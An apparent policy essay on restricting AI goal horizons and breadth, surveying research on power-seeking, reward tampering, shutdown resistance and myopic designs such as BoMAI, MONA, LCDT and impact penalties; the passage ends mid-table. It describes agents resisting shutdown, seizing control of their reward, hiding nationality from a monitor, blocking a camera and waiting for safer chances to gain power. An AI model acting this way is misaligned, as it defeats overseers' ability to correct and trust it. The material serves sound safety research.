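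Gallow finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's desires, and that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. Even the bias towards preserving desires is open to dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that when an agent gives up its goal, this is not in itself a failure to take a means to any goal it still has.

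Gallow's result is a good reason not to infer power-seeking when we know nothing about an agent's goal, but a proposal to restrict broad goals assumes we know something about it. In Gallow's model, how much the agent likes one future is no evidence of how much it likes a nearly identical one. By contrast, an agent that aims to maximise profit values futures with similar profits similarly, and extra money and market access raise profits in a great many futures. The milk agent has no motive to hoard, which supporters of the proposal would predict from its narrow goal.

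Thorstad argues that to support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity, one must show that agents would seek power to that extreme degree. He uses himself as an example. He has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A system with several goals might be restrained in the same way. As evidence that language models understand such limits, he reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

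A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it would do if it had the means to act. The bank example still matters for a rule about scope, because it means that a broad goal isn't enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. A system that cared about human welfare for centuries to come, and also firmly respected people's decisions, would have a very broad goal and might be safe. But someone would need to get those other values right, and a narrow goal would be attractive partly because it leaves less to get right.

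### When power repays its cost

An example with invented numbers shows how the goal horizon affects whether an agent seeks power. Suppose an agent must give up 5 units of whatever it values to gain power, which arrives at step 8 and yields 1 unit at every later step. If the agent's goal horizon is 10 steps, the power yields only 2 units, at steps 9 and 10, so gaining it is not worthwhile. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the agent gives up the same 5 units and gets 992.

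In general, with a goal horizon of *T*, a cost *c*, and power that arrives at step *a* and yields *y* per step, the agent gains if

*T* > *a* + *c*/*y*

For this agent the break-even point is 13 steps. A faster system that could get the same power by step 2 would break even at 7 steps, so even with a goal horizon of 10 it would give up 5 units to get 8. Legislators would therefore have to set the limit for the fastest system the law covers, and lower it as systems improve.

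Discounting has the same weakness. Suppose the agent's goal has no end date but a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent gives up units at step 0 to gain power. If the power arrives at step 8, all the later units together are worth about 3.9 now, less than the agent gives up. At a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth about 91, so the agent would make the trade. The faster system would make it even at a factor of 0.9, because its later units are worth about 7.3.

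Attempts to gain power can also fail. If a failed attempt loses only the original 5 units, an agent with a goal horizon of 1,000 steps would accept a 1 percent chance of success, because that chance of gaining 992 units is worth 9.92 units. The fast agent with a horizon of 10 would need a better than 62.5 percent chance, so good security could deter it by lowering its chance of success to just a half. But if failure means permanent shutdown, an agent with a long horizon would lose all its future work, so it might behave well for a long time while it waited for a safer opportunity.

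The example leaves out some things that matter in practice. Power can grow, as when an agent invests stolen money, which would increase the advantage of a long horizon. The full benefit of power can also come at once. An agent that steals an administrator's password might use it a second later to finish its task, and the length of its horizon would hardly matter.

### Agents that control their own reward

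The same calculation applies to an agent that could take control of the reward it receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the reward function is a computer program, so an agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to alter the program's code or output. Researchers call this wireheading. The paper compares it to an experiment in which rats received electrical stimulation directly in the brain's pleasure centre.

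Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why an agent might come to treat the reward itself as its goal. People send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent must work out what that was. It might conclude that a clean room satisfied them, or that the sending of the reward itself did. As long as the reward arrives whenever the room is clean, the two explanations fit the evidence equally well, and no observation can refute the second. An agent that acts on the second explanation has a reason to control the sending of the reward and ignore the room.

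An agent that plans over a long period would gain much more from taking control of its reward. Suppose taking control requires effort once and then gives the highest possible reward at every later step. The effort might outweigh the extra reward if only three steps are left, but almost any effort is worthwhile if millions are left. People might also notice and try to restore the original arrangement, so the agent would gain from preventing them. It could always reduce the risk of losing control a little more with extra energy, computers or defences.

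In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity." The paper's argument depends on a few assumptions, including that the agent is advanced enough to carry out such an intervention and that it actually learns a goal about reward. A trained system might instead learn a goal about clean rooms, or several loosely connected habits that involve no long-range planning.

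Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about all of them. These include myopia and imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy people's behaviour instead of maximising reward. The power example gives one reason for caution about myopia, which is that even a short episode is too long if the agent can alter its reward and collect the benefit before the episode ends. Cohen still regarded the planning period as important, and in 2024 he and different co-authors proposed that governments restrict long-term planning agents.

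### Finite targets

Even a goal with a small, definite target can give an agent a use for unlimited power. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximises the probability of having made them, it would keep checking and acquiring resources for better checks, much like a chess program that keeps confirming its win. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected value.

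The example depends on Bostrom's condition that the extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. If each check has some downside under the agent's goal, the agent will stop when the next check's downside outweighs its benefit. This is the reasoning behind impact penalties, which subtract value when an agent changes the world more than its task requires.

A deadline helps in a different way. If the goal is to have 32 correct paperclips at noon today, nothing after noon can affect it, so the checking ends then. But the deadline does not limit what the agent does before noon. A slow agent might count the paperclips a few more times, while a very fast one might take over a data centre to analyse photographs of them.

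Another reply is to make the agent a satisficer, which accepts a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose simply making and counting the paperclips has a 96 percent chance of success, and taking over a data centre raises this to 99.9 percent. A maximiser takes over the data centre, but a satisficer with a threshold of 95 percent has no need to, because the simple plan already meets that threshold.

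However, the data centre plan also meets the threshold, and the threshold alone gives a satisficer no reason to prefer the simple plan. It needs another rule, such as considering the simplest plans first or choosing the one that uses the fewest resources. The developer must also choose a realistic threshold. At 99 percent, the simple plan no longer qualifies, and the agent has the same reason as a maximiser to choose the data centre plan. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job, since that could meet the threshold too.

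Whether a 33rd or 34th check serves the goal of making 32 paperclips is partly a philosophical question. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If raising the probability of success by any amount counts as promoting it, endless checking follows from almost any goal whose success is uncertain. A person who asked for 32 paperclips would say the job was finished long before that. A legal definition would need to cover how confident of success a system aims to be, as well as any target number and deadline.

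### Shutdown during a short task

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the well-known example of a robot sent to fetch a cup of coffee. Like Bengio's cancer-curing agent, the robot can't do its job if it is off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even without any wish to live. This is a problem for the proposal because the robot's goal is narrow, involving only one cup of coffee and a few minutes' work.

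Clark gives a general form of this argument in reply to Gallow. If a goal requires the agent to operate for any length of time, shutdown before that time is up makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, however rare such goals might be among randomly chosen ones. Clark concedes that the argument shows only that the agent has some incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent might still comply because resisting would do its goal more harm than good.

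How much the robot would gain by disabling its off switch depends heavily on its goal horizon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance during any errand that someone will switch the robot off for good. If the robot's goal covers one cup of coffee, disabling the switch beforehand is worth a hundredth of a cup, so the robot would have little reason to do it if it took any effort. If the goal is to deliver as many as possible of the next 100 cups, the robot can expect to deliver only about 63 with the switch in place, so disabling it is worth about 37 cups.

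These numbers apply to a robot that takes precautions against a possible shutdown. Russell's example is more troubling when someone's hand is already on the switch. Even for the robot with the short errand, resisting is then worth almost as much as delivering the cup, and blocking the person's arm might take one second. A short horizon doesn't protect against this, because the benefit is immediate.

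Once the robot has delivered the coffee, however, it gains nothing from staying on, so it has no reason to hide copies of itself or prevent a shutdown planned for tomorrow. That is a real advantage over a system with a lasting goal, but the robot could still injure someone during the errand. Clark cites a similar case from the field's standard textbook, in which a chess machine blackmails its opponent because winning is its only objective. The harm to the opponent can last much longer than the match, and the machine's goal gives that harm no weight.

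One remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. If it treats a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that fetching coffee has become a mistake, allowing the shutdown may serve its goal better than resisting. Clark accepts that this can reverse the agent's incentive to resist shutdown, provided that its uncertainty is well founded and people use the switch sensibly. The remedy changes how the agent understands its goal and does not depend on how broad that goal is, so developers could combine it with a narrow goal.

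A system could also resist being shut down without coming close to causing a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that it takes substantial further assumptions to get from the usefulness of self-preservation to a catastrophic difficulty in shutting systems down. A coffee robot that blocks one person's arm has neither the means nor any reason to overpower everyone who might stop it. A much more capable robot might have the means, so the argument for narrow goals still depends on some limit on what a system can do within its time horizon.

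### What remains of the argument

Despite these objections, lengthening an agent's goal horizon adds reasons to seek power and removes none, as long as power never becomes a burden. Take two agents with the same abilities and the same kind of goal, one with a horizon of 10 steps and the other with a horizon of 1,000. If the benefits of a bid for power outweigh its drawbacks within 10 steps, they also do so within 1,000. Many other bids are worthwhile only over the longer period. The claim holds even if Gallow is right that power is useless for many goals, because it compares agents whose goals differ only in their horizon.

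The comparison does not show how strong the motive is in any actual system, or which horizon is short enough. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly says of convergence in general that the philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden." The comparison also holds only for the goal a system has actually learned.

A short horizon also gives uneven protection. It should do most to discourage bids for control that take a lot of time and resources, such as accumulating money and allies over several years. It does much less to discourage quick ones that help with the task at hand, such as blocking an off switch or using a stolen password, and more capable systems will be able to do more things quickly.

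## Designs that limit how far ahead a system cares

A longer goal horizon gives an agent more reasons to seek power, so several researchers have tried to design systems with very short horizons. Each design contains a definition of "short-term" that a legislator could borrow. One definition relies on a number in the training code, another on a locked door, a third on who judges the system's actions, and a fourth on which consequences the system takes into account.

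### Discounting and fixed horizons

The simplest definition of how far ahead a system cares uses the discount factor γ. If the reward is 1 at every step, the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Engineers often call this number the effective horizon and treat it as roughly the number of steps ahead that training takes into account. It is 1 step when γ is 0, 10 when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

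The effect of a legal cap of 1,000 steps would depend on the length of a step. A thousand steps fill two or three pages if each step is one word of output, but last almost four years if each is a day of trading. A developer could comply with the cap while lengthening each step, for instance by scoring an agent once a day instead of after every action.

Discounting also sets a less firm boundary than the word "horizon" suggests. With γ at 0.999, about 37 percent of the total weight lies beyond step 1,000. Even with a lower γ, a large enough distant reward can outweigh everything nearby. With γ at 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts as much as an immediate one if it is about 38,000 times larger. A developer can limit this effect by capping the reward at each step. With γ at 0.9 and a cap of 1, all rewards from step 100 onwards are worth less than 0.0003 in total.

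A fixed horizon is stricter, since it counts rewards in full up to a limit and ignores everything after it. The limit can be a set moment, such as noon on Friday, or the end of a window that moves forward with the system and always covers, say, the next hour. With a set moment, the system has no rewards left to protect once that moment has passed, while a moving window always leaves it another hour of rewards. A system with a moving window therefore always has a reason to prevent a shutdown planned for 30 minutes later.

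Nobody knows how long the limit should be. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post that proposes a different kind of short-sightedness, rejects time limits partly because they depend on a parameter "that we have no idea how to estimate." A system with too short a limit may be too stupid to compete with other systems, while one with too long a limit may have time to gain from deceiving people. The break-even calculation for seeking power has the same difficulty because it depends on how quickly a particular system can gain and use power.

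Designers must also choose which clock measures the limit. Carlsmith notes that an AI system could find ways to stop and start its internal clock. Suppose a system's goal covers everything that happens before its own clock reaches 3,600 seconds. If it can pause the clock, it can extend that hour indefinitely, and it has a reason to do so whenever more time would help. A deadline set by an outside event that the system can't influence would avoid this, though such an event may be hard to find for a very capable system.

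Carlsmith still sees some advantages in short horizons. He expects short-sighted agents to be more likely to give up a form of power once they have finished with it. He also suggests that short-sightedness may be easier to produce and check for than other properties of a system's goals, because it is a rather coarse property. But he expects training on tasks with many sequential steps to produce longer-term goals by default.

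### Short-sighted learners that served the future

Setting γ to 0 seems the safest choice, since it removes every future reward from the calculation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this was enough. It used a very small environment based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, the agent plays against its own previous move.

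| The agent's previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now than cooperating but lowers its next reward by a whole point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A learner that gives no weight to future reward should always defect, so defection is the desired result in this test. Frequent cooperation is a warning sign because it means the learner is giving up reward now for reward later.

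Ordinary learning algorithms with γ at 0 almost always passed. The result changed when Krueger and his co-authors added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learning algorithm. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0 for all of them.

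One explanation is that the copying procedure selects over a longer period than each learner optimizes for. A learner that cooperated a moment ago has a better score now, so the software is more likely to copy it. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced population-based training with another outer procedure, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

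Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so longer intervals can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents, all cooperating and earning 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the software copies it over another agent. On the next round the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because of its previous defection. The software then overwrites the original with the copy, so defection doesn't spread to the other three agents.

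The researchers also got the effect without a population. They used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received, and had the agent move at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move cooperates mostly after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects mostly after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. This can hide the fact that defecting would give a higher reward on any given round.

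To get that last result, the researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of a bad experience with defection and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this preparation, the Q-learning agents always learned to defect. The failures persisted even when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

Krueger and his co-authors proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In most conditions, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent with ten learners and one-step intervals.

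The researchers also tested context swapping in a more realistic setting, a simulated news service whose recommendation system tries to predict what users will click. Such a system can become more accurate by learning to predict its audience better, or by changing that audience until people are easier to predict. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and by more, and context swapping did not prevent this.

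These were toy environments, and the agent in the first one had a single adjustable number. But even one counterexample shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. An inspector would have to check every procedure that selects among versions of a system, including any outside the learning algorithm. A company might train ten sales agents with no weight on future reward, run them for a quarter and keep the one with the best results. That choice could favour an agent that invests in next month's sales, even though the training code does not reward it for doing so.

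### The boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that uses a physical barrier. The system, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The system chooses its actions to get as much reward as possible in the current episode and gives no weight to reward in later episodes.

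The room has one door, and pressing the button that opens it ends the episode before the door moves. Any remaining steps then bring a reward of 0. The system could persuade the operator to do something outside, but by the time the operator had left the room, every reward it is designed to maximize would already be fixed. Gaining power over the outside world would therefore not increase those rewards, even if the system could work out exactly how to gain it.

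This barrier deals with a weakness of ordinary time limits. A very fast system might gain control of a data centre within an hour, but however fast it was, it could not benefit from a data centre outside a sealed room. The goal horizon ends at an event that separates the system's influence on the world from its reward. The episode also has a time limit, but only to ensure that it eventually ends. The argument gives no protection inside the room, where the system could still seek power over anything, including the operator.

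A subtler problem, similar to the one with the clean room, is that past experience can't settle whether the system's reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If the system acted on the second theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after the operator left the room, that would later change the stored number. The system would expect this change to count even though the episode had ended.

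Cohen and his co-authors try to prevent this by making the system favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. If nothing outside can affect the room before the door opens, a theory doesn't need to model outside events until then. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward must model them during the episode, which should take more memory. The design multiplies a theory's initial weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory it needs, so a small β heavily penalises theories that need more memory.

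Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the system will eventually settle on harmless theories and keep to them approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. They found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, but they present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

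As the word "asymptotically" in the paper's title indicates, the theorem applies only after enough episodes. It doesn't establish how many are enough or how the system behaves before then, which is an important limitation. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

The paper shows that a short horizon need not make a system weak. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the system learns from them. Under the paper's assumptions, the system eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the mentor steps in less and less often. Cohen and his co-authors expect it to do far better than the mentor, for example by proposing new cancer research after reading enough about the disease. But nobody could build the system as described, which they call "not remotely tractable," because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternative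 versions of it.

A practical version confined to the sealed room could write a report or a proof, but it could not manage an inbox or repair a live server, because these jobs require contact with the outside world during the episode. Its reward also depends on convincing the operator, so correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and his co-authors regard deception about an answer as a failure that people could notice and correct by trial and error. This seems right for a faulty proof, but less so for a design that is built and widely used before anyone discovers the fault.

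BoMAI's appeal to a legislator is that an inspector can examine a room and a door. Under a rule based on it, the inspector would check whether anything the system does outside the room can affect its reward before the episode ends. Most AI agents that work online would fail that test.

### Immediate rewards for long plans

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to keep some foresight without training the system to pursue distant rewards. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

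Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because reward at the end of an episode strengthens the actions that prepared for it. MONA keeps only the reward for the present step, *r*₀, and replaces all the later terms of the discounted sum with an overseer's judgement, *a*₀, of how much the action improves future prospects. It favours the action with the highest value of

*r*₀ + *a*₀

The overseer can be a person, another AI model or a formula, but must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. For example, a programmer might approve when an agent writes thorough tests, because thorough tests usually help. The agent can then learn to write them without being rewarded for what happens later. It has no incentive to prepare a trick for a later step, because later success doesn't count towards the reward for the current step.

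Farquhar and his co-authors tested the method in three environments. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. It then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. The reward for the tests depended mainly on whether they were valid and correct, and not at all on whether they covered the whole problem.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, good tests it had not seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both models received the same rewards for the same steps, and differed only in whether the reward for the program could also reinforce writing easy tests. The pattern held over ten repetitions.

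In the second environment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time.

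Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it rarely triggered the monitor because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. When the researchers compared rewrites for a Welsh and an English applicant with identical finances, the English applicant's income and expenses sounded more worrying. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and the same change did not affect its score.

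The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera's view and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

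The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent planned in the grid and how accurate the overseer's judgement was. A longer planning period made the camera trick more likely. With a less accurate overseer, the agent needed a longer period to do the job at all. Even when the overseer's judgement was very noisy, some planning periods gave good performance without the trick, but a developer would have to find them.

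These results are good evidence that the method can work, but the language-model tests had only two steps each, and the researchers designed the environments to allow a multi-step trick. A further experiment, in which agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce the lasting collusion between bidders that the researchers expected, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

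### What the overseer may see

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer learns how the action turned out. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated the overseer's approval by giving the rewritten application to a separate, fixed model and checking its decision. The model being trained soon learned to influence that decision through the tone of the rewrite, and nationality affected the loans again. It was still optimising only a single step, but the reward for that step now contained information about the next one.

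Farquhar and colleagues place possible overseers on a scale of safety. At the safe end, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This rules out good plans that the overseers could recognise but not carry out, so the researchers expect that overseers should often estimate how useful the action will be if the agent continues. At the other end, an overseer watches the whole episode and scores the first action by the final result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

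Expert help can cause a similar problem. If the overseer of the loan model asked a prediction market how well each rewrite would work, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed. To verify that a system was short-sighted in MONA's sense, an inspector would need to know where its approval scores came from as well as how many steps the algorithm looked ahead.

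MONA also does not discourage tricks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and earn the reward in that same step. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA only removes the incentive to act now in ways that make future approval more likely.

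The size of a step therefore matters. Farquhar and his co-authors recommend keeping it safely smaller than the smallest step in which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. That might allow a weak agent to do a long piece of work in one step, but they say the limit for a strongly superhuman agent could be severe and its size uncertain. A single web request is a natural step in many systems, but it can transfer money or delete a database.

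Some versions look a fixed number of steps ahead, with approval covering the rest. Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable and more exposed to multi-step tricks, but neither effect is guaranteed. In one example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because the route that looks better over two steps turns out badly on the third. An agent may also stumble on the first part of a long trick because that part earns a high reward immediately, and then find the rest within its planning period. A shorter limit therefore reduces the pressure to find long tricks but does not rule them out.

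The method's drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and his co-authors give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

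In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the overseer's approval exactly measures each action's value assuming the best possible choices afterward, the agent will learn to act as well as possible. If approval measures how well a human expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. Real overseers are less accurate, and the researchers expected MONA agents to earn less reward than ordinary agents almost by definition. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA yet, because they thought that monitoring and correcting the systems of the time would be enough. A rule requiring MONA would have to overcome the commercial advantage of not using it.

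### Ignoring other decision-makers

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a decision rule that limits which effects of its choice an agent considers. LCDT, short for "Lonely CDT", modifies causal decision theory (CDT), a standard rule that tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected consequences. The agent works out these consequences from a diagram of causes and effects, in which some points represent decisions by other agents or by itself at a later time. Under LCDT, the agent first removes the last link in every path from its present choice to any other decision. It then chooses as though its action could not affect what other agents decide or what it will decide later.

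LCDT would prevent most forms of deception, because deceiving someone is useful only if it changes what that person does. In one of the post's test problems, an agent earns points over several rounds for doing what a human would do. But if it deliberately gets all the early rounds wrong, the human will copy it in the last round, which is worth more than the lost points. An agent following ordinary causal decision theory therefore gets the early rounds wrong on purpose. An LCDT agent can't take the human's reaction into account, so it gives the right answer in each round.

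In another problem, the agent is somewhere in a sequence of supervised and unsupervised situations but isn't told which kind it is in. Misbehaving under supervision earns 1 point and ends the sequence, while misbehaving without supervision earns 4. An ordinary agent may therefore cooperate at first in the hope of misbehaving later. The LCDT agent assumes that its action can't affect what the supervisor does, so it always misbehaves. The designers want this result because people can then discover the misbehavior during training.

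LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it", because it assumes the request will make no difference. It also has no reason to prefer a good answer to a bad one if its score depends on a person's decision to approve. LCDT is therefore a poor match for MONA with a human overseer, whose approval is supposed to guide the agent.

The post suggests using such agents mainly to imitate. An agent that predicts what a wise adviser would say, and then says it, doesn't need to influence anyone. A translator could work this way if its goal were to produce what a good human translator would write. The approach wouldn't suit an assistant whose job was to arrange a meeting, because that task consists entirely of changing what other people do.

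LCDT also limits an agent's concern for other agents' decisions rather than its concern for the future. It would not stop an agent from bringing about a result in a hundred years by purely mechanical means. As a legal definition of a short-term goal, it would therefore allow some very long-term goals and forbid a request for help in the next minute.

The rule also depends on the agent labeling people correctly. An agent that represents a person as a decision-maker ignores its influence on that person. But if it represents the person as a collection of nerve cells, none of which makes decisions, the rule has no link to remove, and deception becomes useful again. The post suggests that large language models might label people as agents without special training, because so much human writing treats them that way, but it offers no test of this.

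Relaxing the rule slightly removes most of its benefit. The post considers an agent that can take account of its influence on one further decision before the links are cut. That agent already deceives in the problem with repeated rounds, and it changes its own program in most of the problems where it can.

### Long-term work by short-sighted systems

A limit on goal horizons would be much easier to accept if short-sighted systems could still do long-term work. Carlsmith expects people to want AI systems to help with long-term tasks, such as running a factory for decades.

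Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that short-term systems could supply most of the benefit. In their essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, they reasoned that the world is too unpredictable for extra computing power to give a large advantage in planning many years ahead. People could therefore make the long-term decisions, use AI systems for bounded tasks, and still compete with a system that had long-term goals. The argument assumes that people can tell good work on those tasks from bad, since they would be relying on it.

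Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines that condition with an example. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI system for a plan, carry out the first steps, report what happened and ask for the next ones. The system's only goal is to get a reward for each answer as you receive it, and it isn't powerful enough to take control of the reward. If you can recognise good next steps, its best way of getting the reward is to suggest steps that lead towards the billion dollars.

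The example works because checking a proposal can be easier than inventing it. The system looks further ahead than you do, but only because you reward it for doing so. Once you have scored its answer, it gains nothing from making the plan succeed. Carlsmith suggests thinking of the system as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short-term goal. He considers this much safer than giving one system the goal of making the billion dollars.

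If you judge its plans poorly, the system may learn to propose plans that only sound good. Carlsmith points out that this would at least produce plans that fail, not plans designed to help an AI system take over. A failed plan could still be expensive or harm other people, but its failure would not serve any further aim of the system.

He lists several reasons the example might offer little reassurance. Some important tasks may be too difficult for people to check, let alone perform. Developers may be unable to give a system a reliably short-term goal. The method may also be slower or less profitable than training a system to pursue the long-term result directly, in which case competitive pressure would discourage developers from using it. A legal limit could help with this last problem because it would also bind competitors.

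MONA uses almost the same arrangement as the billion-dollar example, with an overseer who scores each step by its likely contribution to a distant result. Carlsmith thinks this kind of training could also produce the long-term goals it is meant to prevent, even with short episodes and immediate rewards. If a company rewards a system for actions that seem likely to raise profits over the next three years, the system may learn to aim for good scores or for the profits themselves, and the reward alone doesn't determine which.

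Imprecise judgement could add to the danger. An overseer may be able to tell that a decision will help the company over three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of damage elsewhere. Training would then reward a careful long-term goal and a ruthless one equally. Waiting three years to observe the results would show the difference between them, but no developer could train a system through many three-year episodes.

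There is also a reason to want systems to care somewhat about the distant future. Carlsmith gives the case of a user who asks for help building a bomb that will go off in ten years. Developers want the system to refuse, but a system whose goal covered only the conversation would give no weight to the explosion. It could still refuse if its goal included following a rule against helping with bombs. However, someone would have to write a suitable rule for every delayed harm, or rely on people to check the system's work for such harms.

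Carlsmith thinks short-sighted systems could do much of the work that would make AI safer, such as finding faults in code, running brief experiments and drafting research papers for people to review. People can check the results of all these tasks fairly soon. He is less confident that developers will build only short-sighted systems, because a company that wants the highest possible profit next year has an obvious reason to build a system that pursues it.

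The company might not need to train a new model. In the billion-dollar example, a person reads each answer, decides whether to follow it and asks for the next step. A scaffold could do this automatically, sending each result back to the model with a request to continue. The model's goal would still end with each answer, but the model and the scaffold together would pursue the billion dollars for a year. Carlsmith accepts that a powerful short-sighted system could fairly easily become a dangerous long-term one in this way. A rule about goal horizons would therefore need to specify whether it applied only to the model or also to the software around it.

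## Designs that limit how much of the world a system affects

A deadline does not limit what an agent does before it. The other dimension of goal scope is breadth, the range of things a goal is about. The narrower the goal, the more things the agent has no reason to leave alone. A cleaning robot whose goal covers only the dirt on the floor, for example, gives no weight to a vase in its way.

The two main ways to limit a system's effects are to penalise its impact on the world and to restrict its authorized scope, meaning what it has permission to do and use. Researchers have tested impact penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, while companies rely on restricting scope.

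### Attainable utility preservation

McCluskey's candidate for limiting breadth was attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact penalty from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, but harmful accidents tend to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a machine, for example, hinders every plan that needs it. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of other goals will therefore tend to avoid such accidents, even if its designer never mentioned machines.

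The designer gives the agent its main reward function *R* and a set of auxiliary reward functions, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. The agent does not pursue these auxiliary goals, but it estimates how well it could. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest discounted total of reward *R*ᵢ that it could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on pursued only *R*ᵢ. With ∅ standing for doing nothing for one step, the penalty is

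penalty(*s*, *a*) = |*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises an adjusted reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

where scale(*s*) is *Q*₁(*s*, ∅) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅), the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing now. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten changes nothing. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets how heavily the penalty counts.

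Suppose a robot has to carry a part across a workshop. It can go straight through a machine and some open paint pots, or take a slightly longer route around them. The two auxiliary goals are making widgets and keeping the floor clean.

| Action | Main reward | Ability to make widgets | Ability to keep the floor clean | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Adjusted reward (λ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
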